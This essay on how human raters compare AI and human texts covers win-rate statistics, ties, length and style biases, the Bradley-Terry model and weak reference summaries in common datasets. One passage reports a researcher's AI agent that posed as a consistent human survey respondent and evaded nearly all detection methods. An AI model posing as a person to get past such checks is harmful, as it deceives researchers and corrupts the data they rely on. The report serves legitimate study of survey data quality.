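A rater may ask a chatbot which text is better and copy its answer. The best measurements of this kind of help come from writing tasks. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that around 30% of workers on Prolific, a site that recruits people for research, used a language model to summarise medical abstracts. When the researchers explicitly asked workers not to use one and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying, the estimate fell from 27.6% to 15.9%.

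Later estimates vary widely. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. About 9% submitted answers they had apparently not written themselves, despite measures to deter this. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. Rates for side-by-side tests could be lower, because clicking a button is easier than writing a paragraph, or higher, because a click leaves no text for researchers to inspect.

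Even a suggestion from a model can change people's answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled texts, some after seeing a model's proposed labels. Those who saw the proposals often adopted them, and models scored much better when the researchers graded them against the resulting labels. Raters who consulted a model that favours machine-written text could similarly inflate a generative model's score in a side-by-side test. A model's choice is also not a good substitute for a person's. The eight leading models that Ai and colleagues tested each reversed about a quarter or more of their decisions when the researchers swapped the order of the two texts.

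Software can also complete a whole task without a person. Sean Westwood, a political scientist, built an AI agent that answered surveys while keeping up a consistent human persona. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), it evaded nearly all existing detection methods. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing the checks in one survey is much easier than remaining undetected on a platform that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. One of these researchers works for Prolific, which recruits participants for online studies, and another used to advise it.

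*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* looked for such agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and reports detection rates of 11–16% on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less everywhere else. The flagged answers looked more like those of scripted bots than of language models, and differences in the quality of human respondents were a much larger problem. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood told the site that outsiders could not verify the results because Prolific had not made the tool available to them.

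Obvious control pairs do little to screen out raters who let a language model answer for them, and could even increase their share of the remaining raters. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed an attention check that was meant to be easy, while two language models, Gemma3 and o3-mini, passed it. If 5% of applicants used a model and always passed such a check, and 24% of the others passed, model users would make up 18% of the remaining raters. Agreement statistics could hide the problem too, because raters who copy answers from the same model will agree with one another.

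*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect choices copied from a language model. Researchers have a model answer some of the same questions, then measure how far raters agree with each other beyond what the model's answers would explain. Raters who have read the texts should sometimes notice the same things the model missed, whereas raters who merely copy the model will show no extra agreement.

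## What does a win rate measure?

The win rate estimates the probability that a rater drawn at random from the pool, shown the model's text beside the reference for a random input from the test set, picks the model's text. This assumes that every rater reads carefully and that each text's side is randomised.

This probability depends on the raters, the inputs, the references and the question. In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) had three freelancers rank models' summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. When the freelancers ranked the summaries by preference, the model StableLM beat the model FlanT5 54% of the time. With the same summaries, StableLM's win rate rose to 76% when the freelancers were asked which summary best captured the main details. It fell to 47% when they imagined monitoring the news for important world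 events, and to 42% when they looked for the fewest unnecessary details. In *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, Findeis (2026) notes that voters in such tests never have to say what "good" means, because they define it implicitly through their choices.

### Sampling error

If *n* judgments are independent and a share *p* of them favour the model, the standard error of the win rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The observed rate falls within about two standard errors of the true rate 95% of the time. For a win rate of 60% from 900 judgments, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 63%.

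Judgments are rarely independent, because several raters may judge the same pair and each rater usually judges many pairs. If *m* raters judge each pair, and their answers on the same pair have a correlation of ρ, the variance is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as large as the simple formula implies. With nine judgments on each of 100 pairs and a ρ of 0.3, the variance is 3.4 times as large, so the 900 judgments give about as much precision as 265 independent ones. The standard error is then 3.0 points and the interval runs from 54% to 66%.

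The same formula applies when each rater judges several pairs, with *m* as the number of pairs per rater. Some people like the model's style more than others do, so two answers from the same person tend to be correlated. If 20 raters judge 45 different pairs each and the correlation is only 0.05, the standard error is 2.9 points. Giving the same 20 people more pairs could not reduce it below 2.4 points, because the sample would still contain only 20 people.

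Researchers can allow for this by repeatedly resampling raters or documents, each with all their votes, instead of single votes, and recording how much the win rate varies. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, measured the extra variation in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Votes from 2023 and 2024 had 1.71 times the variance given by the simple formula, which makes standard errors about 31% larger. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the ratio was 1.13.

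Small tests can also give the wrong winner. Shaib and colleagues drew 1,000 smaller test sets from their 100 articles. With 25 articles, StableLM's win rate over FlanT5 ranged from 44% to 77%. With 50 articles, the winner never changed, and the researchers concluded that 50 inputs are enough to establish which of two models people prefer. That is reasonable when people clearly prefer one model, but resampling can only show how well a small test reproduces the result on the original 100 articles. StableLM's 54% win rate on those articles is less than one and a half standard errors above one half, even if all 300 of the freelancers' answers were independent. At the same win rate, reaching two standard errors would take more than 600 independent judgments.

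### Ties and majority votes

The rule for ties matters most when ties are common. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, asked people to compare chatbots on several qualities. People declared a tie 10% of the time when they chose an overall winner, but 65% of the time when they judged trust, ethics and safety. Imagine a test with that higher tie rate, in which the model wins 20% of comparisons and loses 15%:

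| Rule for ties | Calculation | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 20 / (20 + 15) | 57% |
| Count each as half a win | 20 + 65/2 | 52.5% |
| Count them as wins | 20 + 65 | 85% |
| Count them as losses | 20 | 20% |

If ties count as wins, the model scores 85%, but its opponent would score 80% under the same rule. A model that was only as good as its references could therefore score well above 50%. The rule is legitimate for claiming that the model's text is at least as good as the reference, and OpenAI's GDPval, a test on professional documents, reports wins plus ties. Readers still need wins and ties reported separately to know how often the model was better. Petrova and colleagues count a tie as half a win, which gives two equal models 50% each.

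Majority voting also changes the win rate. If each of three independent raters has probability *p* of choosing the model's text, the probability that at least two of them choose it is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. An individual rate of 60% becomes about 65% with three raters and about 68% with five. It would approach 100% with enough raters, although each would still choose the reference 40% of the time. By the same formula, the 96% that Ziegler and colleagues reported in 2019 from majorities of three corresponds to an individual rate of about 88%.

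These conversions assume that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose raters choose the model's text 90% of the time on half of the pairs and 30% of the time on the other half. The individual rate is still 60%, but majorities of three would choose the model on 97.2% of the pairs in the easy half and 21.6% in the hard half, for an average of 59.4%, slightly below the individual rate. If the researchers publish only the majority result, readers can't tell which of these situations produced it, so the individual votes are worth publishing too.

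### Slight wins and disastrous losses

A win rate doesn't include the size of each win or loss, so a model can win most comparisons slightly and still do worse on average because of a few disastrous losses. Suppose a council uses a model to summarise 100 public notices. In 90 cases, the model's summary is slightly smoother than an employee's, an improvement readers would value at one point per summary. In the other ten, the model gives the wrong deadline for objections, which readers would count as a loss of 20 points per summary. The model wins 90% of the comparisons, but its summaries are worse by an average of (200 − 90)/100 = 1.1 points.

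Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, object to pairwise tests because people may rightly prefer the system that wins less often if the other sometimes fails catastrophically. They describe a text generator as a lottery, in the economist's sense of a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Each use of the generator draws one text. A rater compares two draws, but the developer wants to know which lottery is better, and preferences about single texts aren't enough to determine that. One person might favour the system that wins most comparisons, and another the one whose worst text is less bad.

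Researchers who average numerical ratings usually assume that a system's quality is the average value, or expected utility, of its texts. This describes people's preferences only if those preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness:* a person can compare any two systems, even if only to call them equal.
- *Transitivity:* someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- *Continuity:* if Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
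- *Independence:* mixing the same third system into both X and Y doesn't change which of them the person prefers.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that independence often fails in practice. If the third system sometimes produces offensive text, mixing it with X or Y could make both mixtures unusable, and a company that had preferred X would no longer care which mixture it got. Averaging across people also requires assuming that everyone agrees on the best and worst possible texts and gives those two texts the same values, which is plausible for translation but not for stories.

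Their detailed argument concerns ratings, and they criticise side-by-side tests more briefly, but a win rate requires an extra assumption because it leaves out the size of each difference. Let *D* be the value of the model's text minus the value of the reference. Ignoring ties, the win rate estimates the probability that *D* is above zero, while the difference in average quality is the mean of *D*. If *D* is spread symmetrically around its mean, the side that wins more often also has the higher average quality. If it is not, the side that wins more often can have the lower average quality, as in the council example, where a few large losses pull the mean below zero.

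Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also tested how much the method matters. They showed 90 crowdworkers five stories from each of five unnamed sources: human writers and four sizes of GPT-3. When the workers rated single stories from 1 to 5, the largest model scored 0.39 points higher than the human writers, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The same workers also estimated the chance that one source was a better writer than another. On average, they gave the human writers a 54% chance of being better than the largest model, which was not significantly different from 50%. The researchers trust the second result more, partly because people in an earlier study couldn't tell that model's writing from a person's. This is weak support, since people may prefer one text without knowing who wrote it. Still, the comparison shows that the same people can favour the model on one question and neither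 side on another.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *DecipherPref*, examined 5,000 of OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, in which raters had marked their confidence. They rated one summary "definitely" better in 30% of pairs and only "possibly" better in 26%. A win rate leaves out both this confidence and the size of the difference between summaries, which confidence indicates only roughly.

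Winning can also involve a trade-off. According to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a June 2026 update on the project that Petrova and colleagues began, people who chose an overall winner preferred the other chatbot on at least one specific quality in about 17% of votes. About 42% of votes were clean sweeps, in which no quality favoured the loser and at most one was a tie. People rated their likelihood of using the winner again at 4.27 out of 5 on average after a trade-off and 4.52 after a clean sweep. The gap is small, so trade-offs alone probably wouldn't overturn a large lead.

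### Raters with different tastes

A win rate of 60% could mean that every rater chooses the model's text 60% of the time, or that 60% of raters always choose it and 40% always choose the reference. A developer would respond to these situations differently, because raters who always prefer the reference might want a different product.

Agreement between raters may not distinguish a slight preference shared by everyone from a split between two fixed camps. If every rater independently picks the model's text 60% of the time, two raters will agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. If 60% of raters always pick the model's text and 40% never do, two randomly chosen raters will also agree 52% of the time. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at repeated choices by the same people. Over 20 comparisons, people with a slight preference would each pick the model's text about 12 times,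 whereas members of the two camps would pick it either 20 times or never.

Real differences between groups are less extreme. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 chatbots. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The chatbot Magistral Medium came second among British participants aged 18 to 34 but tenth among those aged 55 and over. Some of this movement is due to chance, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But the groups were of similar size, so chance should have affected all three comparisons about equally and doesn't easily explain why age mattered most.

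The 2026 update reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in how individuals judge, and that some models rank three to four places higher in one country than in the other. These findings are compatible. If 51% of British raters and 49% of American raters prefer a model to its closest rival, the two models swap places between the countries, even though knowing a rater's country barely helps predict that person's choice. Prolific sells access to research participants and has a commercial interest in studies that compare groups, although the 1% figure does little to support the case for demographic recruitment.

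Pooling groups can hide strong preferences. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, give a hypothetical example in which English speakers prefer Model 1 to Model 3 in 80% of comparisons and Spanish speakers prefer Model 3 to Model 1 in 80%. If the groups are equally large, the overall result is a tie. The researchers also divided real votes from Chatbot Arena by the language of the prompt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model on average, but it did considerably less well on prompts in some languages.

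### The Bradley-Terry model

Researchers who compare several systems often combine the results with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It works like the formula for OpenAI's reward model, but with one score for each system instead of one for each text. If systems *i* and *j* have scores *s*<sub>i</sub> and *s*<sub>j</sub>, then

log-odds that *i* beats *j* = *s*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>j</sub>,

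where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The human references can enter the contest as another system.

With only one model and one set of references, the formula just restates the win rate. A rate of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1 and a gap of about 0.41 between the scores. With more systems, the formula also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has run. Suppose Model X beats the references 60% of the time and the references beat Model Y 70% of the time. The odds are 1.5 and 2.33, and multiplying them gives odds of 3.5 that X beats Y, or a predicted win rate of 78%. Leaderboards usually rescale the scores so that 400 points correspond to tenfold odds. As *RSI Arena* (2026) notes, a lead of 100 points then means an expected win rate of 64%.

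Davidson extended the model to handle ties. If *d* is the first system's score minus the second's, the first system's chances of a win, a tie and a loss are in the proportion e<sup>*d*/2</sup> : ν : e<sup>−*d*/2</sup>, where a larger ν means more ties. With *d* at 0.41 and ν at 1, the first system wins about 40% of comparisons, ties 33% and loses 27%. Petrova and colleagues used a version of this model with separate adjustments for each demographic group.

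Representing each system with one score is a strong assumption. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, hypothetical Spanish speakers prefer Model 1 to Model 2, Model 2 to Model 3, and Model 3 to Model 1. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because Model 3 would have to score both lower and higher than Model 1.

Bakshi and colleagues found a milder failure in 1.8 million real votes. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes that weren't ties, compared with the 60.3% expected from their results against the same other models. Across the whole set, the log-odds between versions of one model were about 1.37 times as large as the scores implied. The researchers' explanation is that closely related models give similar answers, so people compare them on the few details that differ, and the better one wins more consistently. The ratio fell to 1.19 when the researchers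 counted ties as half wins.

It is therefore risky to infer a model's win rate against one kind of text from its results against another. Models trained to imitate a set of references might resemble them enough to produce the same effect, but Bakshi and colleagues only compared models with each other.

### Length

In OpenAI's 2020 study, raters preferred the summaries of a model trained on human feedback to the Reddit references 61% of the time. This model had 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the references, was preferred to them 43% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these results imply that the smaller model would beat the larger one in about 67% of direct comparisons, so feedback training appears to have mattered more than size.

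A larger feedback model, with 6.7 billion parameters, won about 70% of the time, or about 65% after Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for the greater length of its summaries. Their adjustment adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> + γ × ln(*L*<sub>A</sub>/*L*<sub>B</sub>).

Here *L*<sub>A</sub> and *L*<sub>B</sub> are the lengths of the summaries, and γ is how strongly the raters prefer longer summaries. When the two lengths are equal, the last term is zero.

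A win rate of 70% corresponds to log-odds of 0.85 and one of 65% to 0.62, so length accounted for about 0.23 of the log-odds. If the model's summaries were typically 20% longer than the references, the log of the length ratio would be ln(1.2), or 0.18, and γ would be about 1.25. With that value of γ, a summary twice as long as an equally good one would win about 70% of the time.

Length also explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model and an imitation-trained model of the same size. The feedback model kept its lead at every length the researchers examined. The adjustment for length is more credible because the researchers left out very short references, so the data included references about as long as the model's summaries. Without that overlap, they would have had to guess how raters would respond to lengths that were rare in the data.

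The adjusted rate can remove credit for useful content as well as bias. In the invented Harwick example, Summary B is longer partly because it says that 400 children take lessons at the pool. A rater who prefers B for that reason is rewarding useful content. If B had instead repeated the council's decision in different words, the rater might have been rewarding padding. The formula treats both cases alike because it includes only the number of tokens.

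There is some evidence that OpenAI's longer summaries did contain more. When raters scored separate qualities, the feedback models improved most on coverage, or how much of the post's important information a summary includes. But training may also have made the summaries longer than people wanted, because the reward model's scores, which guided the training, were biased against shorter summaries. OpenAI asked raters to improve summaries by editing them, then had other people compare the two versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the new version about 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher no more than 66% of the time.

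The raw win rate is the relevant measure for a developer who will publish the summaries as they are. The length-adjusted rate is more useful for judging how well each source uses a given amount of space. Reporting both shows readers how much the conclusion depends on length.

### What else raters reward

Hu and colleagues looked for other features associated with winning in OpenAI's data. They used GPT-4 to label each summary in their 5,000 pairs, for example as clear, as long or as containing unsupported statements. They then applied the Bradley-Terry model with the features as the competitors. In each pair, every feature found only in the winning summary counted as beating every feature found only in the losing one.

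The strongest feature was matching the post's purpose, such as asking for advice. Clear expression came second, matching the post's style third and fluency fourth. Having no unsupported statements came seventh, just ahead of being among the longest summaries. Having many unsupported statements was the weakest feature. The estimated strengths imply that matching the post's purpose would beat having no unsupported statements about 66% of the time, and that having no unsupported statements would beat having many about 85% of the time.

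This ranking differs from OpenAI's instructions, which listed purpose fourth and style last. Raters may have cared more about purpose and style than OpenAI intended, or summaries with the right purpose may also have tended to capture the essence of the post, which the instructions listed first. The method can't separate these explanations, because when a clear, fluent and long summary wins, the win counts in favor of all three traits. In a manual check, GPT-4's labels for unsupported statements were also wrong 11% of the time. The results are best read as describing the traits of winning summaries.

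The features that matter also vary with the task. Hu and colleagues found a clearer preference for long summaries in news than on Reddit, where the longest summaries had only a modest advantage. In *SocialArena* (2026), a comparison of role-playing chatbots, replies were short and raters had to justify every choice. The winning reply was the longer one in just 51% of comparisons. Prolific's 2026 update reports that winning chatbot answers were, if anything, slightly less wordy than losing ones, although a language model scored the wordiness. Scale AI's users, by contrast, favoured much longer answers. A developer therefore can't reuse a length adjustment from an old test to correct a new one. *RSI Arena* estimated the effect of length separately in two stages of its voting and got coefficients of 0.17 and 0.39, with wide margins of error.

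According to *RSI Arena*, the default ranking on Chatbot Arena (now Arena.ai) has controlled for style since May 2025. The method adds terms for length, headings, list items and bold text to the Bradley-Terry formula. In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent applied a similar method to about 127,000 votes from compar:IA, the French government's chatbot comparison site, and added measures of vocabulary, readability and sentence structure.

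Each feature was measured as the difference between the two answers, in standard deviations. One standard deviation more bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into one of about 52.6% to 47.4%. Greater length went with 8% higher odds. A more varied vocabulary went with 17% higher odds, and is harder to dismiss as superficial because people notice it only by reading. These effects are small in a single vote, but some models use far more formatting than others. After the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places in the ranking, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 48.

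Such estimates are hard to interpret individually because the features tend to occur together. In an analysis of formatting alone, the estimated effects of headings and lists fell by about 60% once the researchers included the other formatting features. The reported margins of error are also probably too small, because the researchers treated every vote as independent even though some people voted repeatedly.

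Zilinskas and colleagues then compared the raw and adjusted rankings with other tests of the models' abilities and found no evidence that the adjusted rankings measured capability better. They recommend publishing both so that readers can see which models' positions depend on presentation.

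## How good are the human references?

A model can win most of its comparisons because its texts are good or because the references are poor. In commonly used datasets, the references are often poor, mainly because people wrote them for another purpose.

### Texts written for other readers

The CNN/Daily Mail highlights are bullet points for a news page, where most readers have already seen the headline, but the dataset leaves the headlines out. According to *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), the dataset began as a test of question answering, and other researchers later adapted it for summarization. Many of its references are the bullet points joined together.

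The opening sentence of a BBC article introduces the rest, so it often contains facts, such as a full name or a date, that the article doesn't repeat. XSum uses that sentence as the reference and removes it from the article, so the source that models and raters see lacks those facts.

Reddit users who add a "TL;DR" know the whole story and may not notice what a stranger would misread. In one example from Stiennon and colleagues, a man asks for tips before a date at the beach. His own summary calls it his first date "after 3 years in a relationship", which sounds as if he is dating again after a breakup. The post says he had a girlfriend for three years but that this is his first date ever. When OpenAI's raters scored summaries out of seven for overall quality, they gave full marks to 23% of the Reddit references and 45% of the summaries by the larger feedback-trained model.

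None of these writers was attempting the model's task, which is to write the best stand-alone summary within a set length. Žagar and Robnik-Šikonja (2020), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Abstractive Summarizer to Less-resource Language*, looked for a large news dataset with real human abstracts and found none in any language. In place of abstracts, a Slovak dataset uses each article's headline and first paragraph, and their own Slovene dataset uses the first paragraph alone. The large datasets with real abstracts cover much longer texts, such as research papers.

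### Low marks for the CNN/Daily Mail highlights

Fabbri and colleagues asked three people who had written about summarization to rate summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles on a scale of 1 to 5. "Consistency" means that the article supports the summary's facts, and "relevance" means that the summary selects the important content. BART is a summarization model from 2019.

| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
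|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |
| Lead-3 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| BART | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.25 |

Copying the first three sentences scored higher than the human reference on all four qualities. Fourteen of the 17 automatic systems in the results scored higher than the references for consistency. The three experts did not work entirely independently, because after a first round with fairly low agreement, they could see one another's marks when they re-examined the scores on which they differed most.

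They complained that many references contained links or teasers for other articles. One, about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ends by telling readers to click for the latest Manchester United news. Another says that "the incident" took place in the Baltic Sea and gives the American and Russian accounts of it, but never says what the incident was. A reader who had seen the headline would presumably have known. The experts gave that reference 2.0 for coherence and 1.7 for consistency.

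OpenAI's raters reached a similar conclusion in 2020. They scored CNN/Daily Mail summaries one at a time on a seven-point scale, and lead-3 averaged 6.23 against 5.54 for the references. Lead-3 was about 50% longer, which helped it cover more of the article. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that it would score 5.68 at the references' average length, so length accounted for most of the gap but not all of it.

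The researchers suspected a mistake and checked the ratings by hand. On 20 of 143 articles, raters had scored lead-3 at least three points above the reference. They found the raters' explanations for these scores reasonable. Thirteen of the 20 references left out a key point, and ten added information not in the article, so at least three had both faults. The researchers concluded that treating the highlights as reference summaries could be a problem.

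Leaving out those 20 articles would raise the references' relative score by about half a point and remove most of the gap. That calculation favours the references a little, because it keeps the seven articles where they beat lead-3 by a similar margin. Even so, a minority of very bad references seems to account for much of the gap. The remaining references were not especially easy to beat. OpenAI's larger feedback model, trained on Reddit posts, averaged only 5.25 on the same news articles, although its summaries were little more than half as long as the references.

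### Unsupported statements in XSum

For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues asked trained annotators to compare 500 XSum references with their articles, with three people checking each reference. In 76.9% of the references, all three marked at least one word as unsupported by the article.

The annotators distinguished two kinds of unsupported content. They found that 7.4% of references misrepresented something in the article and 73.1% added something that a reader could not infer from it, with some references doing both. For example, a reference about Zac Goldsmith's campaign to become mayor of London adds that the election was in 2016, which the article does not mention.

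That date is correct, and most of the journalists' other additions probably are too. Maynez and colleagues presumed so without checking, but they did check the additions made by four summarization models of the time. In the best of these, BERTS2S, 26.9% of summaries had no unsupported content, slightly more than the 23.1% of references, but more than 90% of the unsupported content it did add was wrong.

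A rater who has only the shortened article cannot tell a true detail the journalist added from one a model made up, and should mark down both when checking accuracy against the source. In an XSum comparison, the reference would then lose partly because of how researchers built the dataset, not because the journalist wrote badly.

### New summaries from freelance writers

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2024), Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues measured how weak the dataset references were and then paid people to write better ones. They tested ten language models, all from 2022 or earlier. The strongest overall was Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

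Mechanical Turk workers rated summaries of 200 articles, half from CNN/Daily Mail and half from XSum. Most of the automatic systems scored better than the references. On XSum, the references averaged 0.37 for faithfulness, on a scale where 1 means that every rater called every summary faithful, while Instruct Davinci averaged 0.97. The references also made models worse when used as examples in the prompt. With five XSum references in its prompt, Instruct Davinci's faithfulness fell to 0.77.

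The researchers then used Upwork to recruit six freelancers with experience of writing blog posts, product descriptions or similar text, choosing them by their performance on five trial articles. The freelancers earned $4 for each summary of about 50 words, written as if for a newsletter about the news. Each of 100 articles got summaries from three of them. For the BBC articles, the researchers restored the opening sentence that XSum removes. Instruct Davinci usually overshot its word limit, so to match the freelancers' length they asked it for 25 words and got about 50.

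An example in Zhang and colleagues' 2023 preprint shows how much the assignment matters. A Daily Mail article describes a £140,000 Hermes handbag. The dataset reference calls it a "rare tote", omits the price and mentions Hermes only in its last sentence, which says that two celebrities are fans of the brand. The freelancer's summary starts with Hermes, gives the price and explains why experts consider the bag a good investment.

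Mechanical Turk workers rated a random 100 of the freelancers' summaries, and the researchers set the results beside the earlier ratings:

| Source | Faithfulness (0 to 1) | Coherence (1 to 5) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The model scored 0.95 points higher than the dataset references for relevance but only 0.14 points higher than the freelancers, who scored higher than the model for coherence. Comparing the model only with the dataset references would have greatly overstated its advantage over people.

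In the side-by-side test, six raters judged the same 100 pairs without knowing which summary came from the model. They could call a pair equally good. One of the six was also one of the freelance writers. Overall, the raters preferred the model's summaries and the freelancers' summaries equally often. They barely agreed on which summary in a pair was better (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), but agreed more on which contained more facts (0.32). They judged the freelancers' summaries to contain more facts 51.1% of the time.

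Zhang and colleagues found that each rater consistently leaned towards either the model or the freelancers, and they put this down to taste in style. The two did differ in style: the passages that Instruct Davinci copied from the article averaged 12.1 words, compared with 2.1 for the freelancers. The rater who had also written summaries copied little in them, yet preferred the model's 57% of the time. People may therefore not choose the kind of summary they would write themselves, but with only 100 pairs, chance could explain this rater's result.

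The overall tie is imprecise as well. Six raters judging 100 pairs each give 600 judgments. If answers from the same rater had a correlation of only 0.05, the 600 judgments would provide about as much information as 100 independent ones, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 40% to 60%. The result rules out a large advantage for either side but not a moderate one.

Such low agreement is common when both summaries are good. In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023), the researchers carefully compared a large model's summaries with those of smaller models, and their own average agreement was 0.044. Typically, either everyone favoured the large model's summary, or both summaries were good and the judges split.

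The freelancers had the same task as the model, so their summaries are much fairer examples of human writing than the dataset references. But they come from only six writers, none chosen for experience in editing news, and the model they were compared with is several years old.

### "Summarization is (Almost) Dead"

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, drew a much stronger conclusion from a comparison with dataset-style references. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on summarising single news articles, groups of news articles, dialogue and computer code, and on summarising English news in Chinese. For each of these five tasks, two graduate students compared every pair of summaries for 50 items, and they agreed moderately well (kappa = 0.558). In every task, the students preferred the language models' summaries to the human ones more than half the time.

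The researchers sensibly used new source texts from after September 2021, when the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the references. But for the news and dialogue tasks, they got the new references from the same kinds of source and by the same methods as the makers of the old datasets. For the Chinese task, they ran their English news references through Google Translate and had a linguistics student correct the result. The "human-written" references therefore had the same defects as the old ones.

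Some of the human references given as examples are flawed. One, for a television news programme, consists of three headlines, about weapons for Ukraine, Fox News and missing people in Turkey. Another begins "They found a woman lying on the ground" without saying who "they" are. It also says that two deaths occurred within three months, where the article says only "several".

Pu and colleagues also had annotators count sentences with unsupported content:

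| Task | GPT-4 | Human references |
|---|---|---|
| Single news articles | 8 | 13 |
| Groups of news articles | 5 | 62 |
| English news in Chinese | 16 | 15 |
| Dialogue | 5 | 15 |
| Computer code | 9 | 46 |

Two tasks account for 108 of the 151 unsupported sentences in the references. In those two tasks, 73% and 89% of the errors were additions from outside the source, which is also the most common kind of error in XSum. Some of these additions may be true, written by people who knew more than the source contained. On the other three tasks, the totals are much closer, with 29 unsupported sentences for GPT-4 and 43 for the references.

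The study is good evidence that GPT-4 wrote better stand-alone summaries than the references these datasets supply. Pu and colleagues also made the broader claim that most summarization research was no longer needed. To support it, they looked at 100 recent papers and found that about 70% mainly proposed a new method and tested it on standard datasets. Weak references are a good reason to doubt the value of such tests, but they don't show that models have matched competent human summarizers. Pu and colleagues wrote that future references would need to come from human experts.

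Researchers with similar results have been more cautious. In *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (2024), people compared one human summary of a scientific paper with two by language models and gave 83% of their "best summary" votes to the models. Random voting would have given the models 67%, since they wrote two of the three summaries. The researchers said they did not aim to claim that the models' summaries were superior.

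*Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, the 2026 reply by Liu and colleagues, tested five much newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On five-point scales, annotators rated the human references 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' summaries for informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 for coherence. The human advantage in informativeness and faithfulness was larger when people wrote new summaries for the study. Existing references are therefore not always worse than the output of even recent models.

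### Trained writers against small models

In *Benchmarking Abstractive Summarisation*, Touileb, Mikhailov and colleagues (2025) found a strong preference in the other direction, for human summaries. They hired three native Norwegian speakers with training in journalism or media studies to each summarise the same 63 news articles. The writers were told to cover who, what, where, when and why in at most 700 characters, and one of the prompts for the models gave nearly the same instructions. Volunteer colleagues of the researchers then chose between a human and a machine summary without knowing which was which. They picked the human summary 138 times and the machine summary 8 times, a human win rate of about 95%.

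Touileb and colleagues compared the human summaries with those of weak models. They used nine open models, none with more than 13 billion parameters and apparently none trained to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues had found that this training mattered more than size. On CNN/Daily Mail articles, GPT-3 scored 2.65 for coherence without it and 4.15 with it. Some of the models' Norwegian summaries stopped in mid-sentence, repeated the prompt or made the same statement more than ten times. One confused Bill Clinton with Hillary Clinton. Touileb and colleagues acknowledged that commercial models might do better, but chose open ones so that others could repeat the work.

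A model's large win over a run of bullet points is poor evidence about every human writer, just as 138 wins to 8 for Norwegian journalists is poor evidence that they write better summaries than every language model.

### What a win over a weak reference implies

Suppose a model beats a dataset's references 70% of the time. Its win rate against a competent writer depends on how often that writer would beat the same references. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a writer who beats the references 85% of the time would beat the generative model in about 71% of direct comparisons. If the writer beats the references 60% of the time, the generative model would win about 61% of direct comparisons. The 70% win rate alone cannot show which case is true.

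A weak reference doesn't count against the model either. Instruct Davinci easily outscored the dataset references and then did about as well as paid writers. A developer who learns that the references were poor can no longer use them to judge how the model ranks among human writers, and needs a better comparison.

Some researchers have replaced weak references with model output. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) grades small models by their similarity to summaries from larger ones. This may rank the small models more accurately, but it cannot show how any of them compares with people.

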